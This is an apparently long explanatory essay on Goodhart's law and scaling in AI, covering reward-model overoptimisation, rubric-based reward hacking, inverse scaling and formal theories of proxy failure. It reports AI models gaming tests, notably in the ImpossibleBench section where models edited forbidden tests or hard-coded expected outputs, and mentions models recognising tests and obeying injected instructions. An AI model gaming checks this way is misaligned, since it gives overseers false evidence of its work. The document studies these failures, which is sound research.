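Sutton's alternative is a system that acts, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It can learn from the results whether it was right, whereas a model that predicts text learns only what a person would have written. Patel objected that post-training already gives models goals, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be calculated, while a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical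 world.

Sutton also says that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, finds a solution to the training problems, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the procedure makes it more likely to find the one that works on new data. When a model does generalise well, he says, it is because researchers experimented until it did. The results on text from July 2026 make a strong version of this claim doubtful. The larger Qwen2.5 models consistently predicted that text better, and it is unlikely that this happened because people adjusted each size separately. Researchers may still have found the overall design by trial and error, with scale then making it work better.

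Patel replies that imitation and experience complement each other. Models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training with rewards, but they couldn't have started that training from nothing, because a model that never gets an answer right never earns a reward. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which is limited but perhaps a necessary step towards something better. Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, adds that relearning what people and evolution have already discovered would take an enormous amount of computation. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi explains Karpathy's argument that animals don't start from nothing either, since evolution has prepared their brains.

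Sutton agrees that starting from human knowledge needn't do harm in principle. He objects, again on historical grounds, that researchers who start that way get locked into that approach and others overtake them. He also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and doesn't have to hold for the next 70 years. The models that lead today's broad benchmarks all began with human text, which favours Patel's account of how to get this far but doesn't settle whether Sutton's forecast is right.

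Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that it is a mistake to rely on text written by models to make up for the shortage of human text, because people still have to decide which artificial data is good. When the interviewer pointed out that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulations, Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulations and keep correcting them. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in this argument, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn from their own experience.

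### Rogers's questions about data

In slides for a 2026 conference, Rogers asks those who think computation is the answer to explain why scaling requires more data as well as more computation, why models consistently do worse out of distribution, and why developers optimise their data mixes for benchmarks.

These questions are a problem for the view that scale is all a model needs, but less so for Sutton, who never claimed that learning works without data. Models can also do worse out of distribution and still improve with scale, as the ImageNet experiments showed.

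The question about data mixes is the hardest to answer. A developer with a limited budget has to choose some mix, and benchmark scores are a convenient guide. But if more computation made the choice unimportant, developers would have little reason to work so hard on the mix. Rogers's ICLR Blogposts essay explains the benefit of tuning it by how language is distributed. A few patterns are very common and a great many are rare, so almost any large sample covers the common ones. Developers can fix the failures they notice on rare patterns, but they don't know which other patterns they are missing. If so, tuning the mix will mostly help with future benchmarks that resemble the current ones.

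Rogers also cites FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. OpenAI reported results on it while having special access to its data, and the benchmark's creators had not disclosed that access. Rogers argues that using such data even just to select other training material would put human knowledge into the model. Developers might find this worth doing, but the example doesn't show that OpenAI did it. Google's Gemini 3 later reportedly scored higher without special access, though Rogers is wary of scores from closed systems.

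### Self-improvement against benchmarks

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research and then quickly improve themselves until they surpass people at everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that a system doing this in isolation would improve mainly on its benchmarks, so it would appear to approach superintelligence while its gains failed to carry over to the outside world.

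Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. For most work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job step by step. He compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. Reed therefore expects progress in most other fields to depend on using AI systems in the economy and collecting data on the results.

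Reed considers three ways around this. Models might learn from fewer examples, but that doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. They might practise in simulations, but researchers need access to the real task to tell whether a simulation is accurate, and in markets some of the information doesn't exist until people respond to an actual product. Or a system might learn quickly once it leaves the laboratory, but he doubts that anyone could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

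One reader objected in the comments that generalisation can improve suddenly after long training, so a lack of transfer so far may not last. The reader also thought companies could get enough data by starting with industries where AI is easy to introduce. That would weaken Reed's practical conclusion but not his claim about isolated systems.

Reed also understates how much benchmark gains carry over to other work. He cites the finding that maintainers would reject much of the code that passes SWE-bench's tests, but newer models did better by the maintainers' standard too. Claude Fable 5.2 earned most of the points on Epoch AI's unpublished work tasks, which developers could not train for. Some of what models learn from text and graded exercises evidently transfers to work they have not practised.

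Even if Reed is right about most fields, AI systems could still speed up programming and AI research, where he agrees that practice is available. *Rebooting the Singularity* gives a philosophical defence of the idea that AI could bring rapid progress by contributing to its own development. It presents a weaker version of this idea as much easier to defend than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

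An isolated system could also keep some tests out of training and use them only to check its successors. This would expose memorised answers and narrow tricks, but not a mistake shared by all the tests, such as a wrong assumption about what customers want, because the system would have no customers to correct it.

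## When stronger optimisation lowers the real result

Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the goal stops improving or gets worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a sign of it that researchers can look for during training. Let Ĵ(t) be a model's score on the proxy after t training steps, and J(t) an independent measure of how well it does the task. The sign is a step at which

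Ĵ(t + 1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t + 1) < J(t)

A flawed proxy can also do harm without this pattern. A model may exploit the flaw from the start, or its proxy score may rise while the real result stays the same.

The effect of stronger optimisation depends on what a developer increases. Training for more steps, or choosing from more candidate answers, has often lowered the real result in the end. Using a larger reward model to score the answers has mostly raised it. The evidence on training a larger model is mixed.

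### A reward model standing in for people

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They used 90,000 of this gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

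The experiments optimised against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to the same request, and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. The model stays the same, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and the pressure grows with the number of training steps.

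Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / P₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. P₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, P(y) is the probability after optimisation, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose only two answers are possible and the starting model gives each half the time. If optimisation raises one of them to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows directly from n:

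KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the starting model. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α is the rate at which the gold score rises at the start, and β determines how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Multiplied out, the formula is αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at

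d = α/(2β)

The first curve's gain is α²/(4β) at its peak and zero at twice the peak distance. By the same method, the second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The table shows an invented example of best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Number of answers (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
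| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Someone who saw only the proxy score would not notice the decline, because the best proxy score keeps rising as the number of answers grows.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found both formulas by trying different curve shapes, so the formulas describe the fall in the gold score but don't explain it.

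Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how hard the two methods optimise. Developers often add a penalty on this divergence. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result might differ with other training settings.

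### Larger reward models and more preference data

β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger. In the invented example, halving β while keeping α the same would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double the peak gain. A larger reward model can therefore withstand more optimisation before the real result declines.

More preference data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and they improved beyond that number.

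Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M. By this formula, it would double the useful distance and raise the best gain by about 41%.

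Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The results are therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root in the formula. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model, and the formula has not yet been tested on a model that changes during training.

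Fresh data can also help during training. If α and β stay constant, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to ten would add as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains.

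### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

It can help to use a reward model larger than the model it trains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as reward models, or judges. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes served as the gold evaluator. Ratings are in Elo points, which rise as a model's stories win more comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter writer reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion judge.

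These judges gave a verdict without explanation. Others reasoned before deciding, and they agreed with the gold evaluator more often on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak. An earlier version of one reasoning judge was also better for training writers than a later version, though it agreed with the gold evaluator less often (79.2% of the time, against 82.3%). As a writer trains, the judge has to assess stories increasingly unlike those it learned from, so its accuracy on human stories only partly predicts how well it will train a writer.

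A gold evaluator can also miss flaws. In one of the best-rated groups of stories, 94% began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the model trained without a reasoning judge in 42, which is too close to half to confirm an advantage for those stories. Gao and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation, because it measures the difference between a proxy and a gold model that is itself a reward model. It doesn't measure any further difference between the gold model and what people want.

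### Larger models under the same reward

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited flaws in the reward model sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers caution that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

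In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) sorts published findings by whether a risk gets worse with scale. The findings on overoptimisation are mixed. In one experiment that trained models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Most of the comparisons Canale collected involve only two to five model sizes from one family.

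Raychev and colleagues' results give more reason for concern about model size. They trained models of four sizes with the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge for about 460 steps. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, reached their best gold rating near the end. The 4-billion model peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. The largest model still had the highest peak, so its size was an advantage if training stopped in time. With the judge that didn't reason, larger models simply did better.

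This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak's position in KL divergence rather than steps. Both results could be true if the 8-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point with each step.

### Checklists as rewards

Developers increasingly reward open-ended answers by a checklist, or rubric, written for each question. A language model marks which points an answer satisfies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the grading.

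At each checkpoint, the researchers took the points that the grader had begun to credit since the last checkpoint and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The weak grader often credited an answer that met only half of a requirement or merely mentioned the right topic.

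The size of the trained model made little difference. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% with the weak grader and rose by about 25 points.

The overall result also got worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical answers. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising at the end, when it reached 0.316.

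*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for another model trained on medical checklists. The model's gold score on unfamiliar, harder questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Better grading can't fix a checklist that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who assessed overall quality without the checklist preferred the original model, while judges who used the checklist preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The checklists mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the model could reliably raise its score by adding more.

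### Larger agents that pursued the wrong goal better

An earlier study of simpler programs found clearer harm from size. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic restrictions, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each somewhat different from the true reward, and varied the agents' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. As agents got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

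In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small agents merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large agents stopped the car permanently. Suppose 21 cars would all travel at 50 km/h if the last one joined, but the other 20 could travel at 60 km/h if it stopped. Stopping it raises the average speed from 50 to about 57 km/h, even though that car never completes its journey.

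Most of the proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. An agent that maximises a measure can therefore do badly on the real goal, even when the two correlate well in ordinary cases.

Pan and colleagues also varied the amount of training in Riverraid, using a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying. Longer training first raised both the proxy reward and the true reward, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

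Whether some of the five cases count as failures depends on the goal. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was the total cost of treatment. A patient with good insurance might consider it a success. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger agents usually also scored more points, which was the true reward.

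These agents learned only from their reward, so extra size mainly helped them pursue it. A larger language model also has more knowledge from pretraining, which may be why size did less harm in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

### Tests that only rule-breakers can pass

A model can also exploit a flawed measure during a single task, without further training. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. In one version, they changed the expected result of a single test, so that a function described as adding two numbers might have to return 5 for 2 + 2. In the other, they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the written description and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the ideal score was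 zero.

The harder set consists of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Zhong and colleagues removed altered tasks if the original human solution or the unchanged code could pass the tests. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that returned the expected result for each test.

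Stronger models generally did this more often, but Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did it less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7, so the tendency evidently depends on training as well as ability. The developers haven't published these models' sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The link with ability may also be partly circular, because the models could see the tests on the ordinary tasks too, and a model that passes them by any means will look more capable.

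The rates also depended heavily on how the tasks were set up. On 103 shorter problems, each with one altered test, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. When those problems had contradictory tests, its rate was 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, although the instructions did not significantly affect scores on the ordinary problems. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 hand the task back to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option helped much less with Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced the rates to almost zero for all models but also lowered their scores on ordinary tasks.

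Few real tasks contain deliberate contradictions, but many benchmarks have faulty tests, including SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI's audit showed. A model can therefore score higher by being more inclined to do whatever passes the tests, even when the tests are wrong.

### Language models that got worse with size

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models get better at predicting text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find examples, with prizes of up to $100,000. They received 99 entries and tested them on several model families, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs.

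Eleven tasks won a prize, and people found nearly all of the questions easy. In one task, the model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". In another, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected it. A third added "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models guessed, while many larger ones confidently answered as if the "not" were absent.

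McKenzie and colleagues gave all eleven winners the lowest level of prize, partly because no entry convincingly demonstrated serious real-world consequences. The contestants had also set out to find failures, so the eleven winning entries are weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in standard benchmarks, depending on the benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. Some problems will show this pattern by chance, so the real share may be lower. Even at face value, the figures mean that size did no harm on roughly nine problems in ten.

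### Why predicting text rewards some mistakes

For some of the prize tasks, the proxy itself is at fault. In ordinary text, "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always continues with "fonder", so a model lowers its loss by assigning that word a higher probability. Nothing in the training objective gives priority to an instruction a few words earlier. The better the model learns the usual continuation, the harder it is for an instruction to override it.

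Training text also contains people's mistakes, and a good predictor has to predict those too. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, larger models of the time were less likely to answer correctly. Programmers who have made one error are also more likely to make another, so a model that sees faulty code can lower its loss by predicting more errors. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger models wrote correct programs after faulty code more often than smaller ones did, but also had a wider gap between their results after clean code and after faulty code, the same pattern as with benchmark scores.

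Fine-tuning can correct such habits but sometimes strengthens them. On the task of repeating misspelt sentences, inverse scaling was stronger in two families of models further trained on people's ratings.

Other prize tasks contain an easier task that a model can do by mistake instead of the real one. In the questions with "not", the easier task is to answer the original question. A model that can't handle the format scores about 50% when there are two options. One that gets 80% of the original questions right but ignores "not" scores 20%. A still better model that takes "not" into account should score well again.

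Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found this kind of recovery in Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Scores still fell with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. With one worked example added to the prompt, the four remaining declines also levelled off or reversed.

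The recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on some of the prize tasks but did worse on the altered sayings than every GPT-3 model. Performance could also improve with model size and then decline. When a text contained an instruction that the models had been told to ignore, medium-sized models did better than small ones, but the largest models increasingly obeyed it.

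### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning before an answer usually improves results, as it did for o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning made results worse.

One task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The models tended to keep returning to the irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use everything in the question.

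The Opus 4 result is stronger evidence than the R1 result because the researchers controlled the length of Opus 4's reasoning by asking for different amounts. For R1, the drop appeared only when they did not set the length and ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. A model may reason longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the error causes the length. On logic puzzles, several models did better when asked to reason more, even though their longest answers were less accurate when no length was requested.

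Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, and did little harm on the prize tasks where larger models had done poorly. Gema and colleagues conclude that larger size and longer reasoning cause different failures. A future benchmark with many irrelevant details could therefore rank the same models differently depending on how long each one reasons.

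## Theories of proxy failure and what they predict about scale

Stronger optimisation has lowered the real result in some experiments and improved it in others, so a useful theory of proxy failure should let us predict which will happen. Several researchers have tried to make Goodhart's law precise enough to make such predictions. Most of their theories describe the proxy's errors or the strength of the optimisation, but not the size of the model. To apply them to larger models, we have to add an assumption about what size changes.

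### Garrabrant's four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant work with a classification that Scott Garrabrant had proposed earlier. It has four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. A measure consists of the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest values also favors lucky noise. Suppose a developer tests ten models on 100 questions, and each model would get 70% right in the long run. Each score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the best of the ten will typically score about 77%. On a fresh test it will score about 70%, so the published score is about 7 points too high even though nobody cheated.

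If the models really differ in ability, the one with the highest score is still the best choice. This variant therefore predicts that scores will drop on a future benchmark but better models will tend to stay ahead. The ranking hardly changed on the rebuilt ImageNet test, which fits the second prediction, but chance explains only about one point of the drop. Larger models' scores should drop more only if developers choose them from more candidates, which is unlikely when each training run is so expensive.

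Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that this can happen because the relation was a simplification that worked only within the observed range, or because the relation itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. SWE-bench Verified seems to have such a boundary. Based on OpenAI's audit, a model that couldn't guess hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. Better programming can raise a score up to that point, but any further gain requires a lucky guess or prior knowledge of the problems.

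The strongest models reach such a boundary first, so this variant predicts that they will lose the most on the next benchmark once they are close to the old one's limit. It doesn't predict this for FrontierCode 1.1, where the best model scored 54.6%. There, the models with the best scores on the new version also had the smallest gaps.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation and the action changes it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but they correlate less than before because the pupils now differ less in test-taking skill, one of the traits that linked the tests.

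In the study of 61 language models, by contrast, agreement between benchmarks rose after every model had practised, probably because the models had earlier practised for some benchmarks and not others. Equal practice removed a difference that affected each benchmark separately, whereas the teacher reduced a difference that affected both tests.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. A buyer uses a benchmark to find a good model, and a developer who knows this can train on the benchmark or publish only the most flattering results. This variant predicts that scores will be less reliable on famous public tests than on private ones, whatever the model's size. Size could matter if the model itself behaves differently when tested. Canale cites evidence that models get better at telling tests from ordinary use as they scale, although nobody has varied size alone. Such recognition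 would mostly distort tests of behaviour, such as honesty, because noticing a test doesn't enable a model to solve a harder equation.

### Choosing a model and training a model

Choosing between finished models by their test scores can't produce the causal variant, because the choice doesn't change the models. A buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard may still encounter the other three variants.

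Training towards a test removes this protection, because each training step changes the model in ways that can raise the score without improving ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably learned hidden test rules this way during post-training. Trying many training recipes and keeping the one with the best score falls between selection and training. The developers only select at the end, but each recipe changes the model, and some recipes may raise the score by making the model more familiar with the test.

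A gain can still be real after the protection is lost. SWE-2's gain from specialised training, for example, carried over in full to a later coding benchmark. We can use the classification to identify training towards a test as a risk, but not to predict how much of a particular gain will carry over.

### How rare large errors make selection useless

The harm from random error depends on how often very large errors occur. Let the measure be

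M = G + X

where the goal G and the error X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate's measured value is 4, its expected true value is 2. The goal and the error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the total. In general,

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

where E[G | M = m] is the average true value of candidates with measured value m, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If abilities and errors both had a standard deviation of 5 points, a model that scored 20 points above average would be about 10 points above average in ability. Choosing a higher scorer always helps here, but only half as much as the scores suggest.

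Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, because the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Suppose half of all candidates have a true value of 0 and half have a true value of 2, so the average is 1. Let the probability of an error of at least x be 1/x² for any x above 1, and keep only candidates with a measured value of at least 10. A candidate with a true value of 0 passes if its error is at least 10, which has a probability of 1/100. A candidate with a true value of 2 passes if its error is at least 8, which has a probability of 1/64. About 61% of the candidates that pass therefore have a true value of 2, and the average true value among those that pass is 1.22.

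The table shows the average true value of the survivors for this error and for two others.

| Minimum measured value | Heavy-tailed error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.76 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

With the heavy-tailed error, stricter selection eventually loses its benefit. When a candidate needs an error of about 100 to qualify, having a true value 2 higher barely improves its chances, so good and bad candidates qualify almost equally often. With normal error, an error of 8 is so much more likely than one of 10 that nearly every candidate that qualifies has the higher true value.

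Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to its level before selection as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. The word "catastrophic" overstates the first result, in which extreme selection produces no improvement on average.

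Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 from a Llama model, and searched for unusual sequences with very high rewards. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous and a more thorough search might have found larger values.

Benchmark accuracy can't be strictly heavy-tailed because it can't exceed 100%, but a few very large errors can have a similar effect. The "Benchmaxx" model scored more than twice as high on BBH as the next-best model built on the same base. If most of that difference came from familiarity with the benchmark, anyone who picked the top scorer would have selected for error.

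### How strict can selection be?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The strong version holds for part of the table's heavy-tailed column, where the average true value falls from 1.80 towards 1.

They also estimate how soon harm can begin. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal among all candidates, the error's standard deviation as a share of the goal's is

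ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With some heavy-tailed errors, keeping less than about a fraction ε of the candidates can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 gives an ε of about 48%, so even choosing the top third could be too strict. A correlation of 0.99 lowers the limit to about 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures depend heavily on the distributions, so they don't apply to every benchmark. When the goal also has a heavy tail, harm can begin much later. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it starts only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure works very well among the highest-scoring candidates.

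El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose developers underestimate how much its recommendations change users' tastes. Across 100,000 possible settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best true score was 56,539. They don't offer this simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems, but it does show that no fixed test can measure how a system will change the people who use it.

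We can use these results to predict how larger models will do only if we know how size affects both ability and the largest errors. Selecting by score should work better among large models if size mainly raises ability, and worse if it mainly allows a few models to memorise whole tests.

### When errors depend on ability

The simplest tail results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is unlikely for benchmarks. If every model has memorised the same share of a test, the resulting error is smaller for more able models, because they could have solved more of the memorised questions anyway.

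Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases in which goal and error are related. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal's share of a very high measured value is about

(Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2 × Cov)

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be small when the goal is high. Take a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5. With no covariance, the goal makes up 67% of a very high measured value. A covariance of 0.3 reduces its share to 62%, and one of −0.3 increases it to 78%. Contamination that helps weak models more than strong ones may therefore do less harm to selection than independent errors of the same size.

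In all these cases the correlation between measure and goal weakens among the top candidates, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. It could easily mislead someone who compares only the best few models. Their scores might be almost useless for telling which of them is best, even though all of them are much better than the average model.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the candidates with the lowest true values have the largest errors, so strict selection drives the goal towards its minimum. A benchmark could behave like this if the developers of the weakest models were the most willing to train on its questions. In this example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the shape of the tail alone doesn't determine the harm.

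Kwa and colleagues give an example in which even harmless-looking errors cause failure. The goal follows a standard normal distribution. For candidates within 1 of the average, the measure has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. For all others, the measure is exact. The error averages zero for every value of the goal, and large errors are rare. But a candidate with a measured value of 6 is far more likely to be an ordinary one with a large error than an exceptional one, so under strict selection the goal falls back to its average.

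They think dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Answers that exploit a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike.

### Moving away from familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it works in the behaviour they have seen or imagined. The paper calls the rule that produces this behaviour the base policy. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that gives a lower true reward than the base policy did.

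They prove a lower limit on the true result:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows quickly when an agent often does things that were previously rare. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 2 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If it is 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

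Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings, including traffic control, insulin treatment and a language model trained with a reward model. Unrestricted optimisation did worse than the base policy in all five. For the language model, the true score, which came from a larger reward model, fell from 16.4 to 9.2. A penalty on the χ² divergence raised it to 16.9 instead, slightly above the 16.8 they got with the usual KL penalty.

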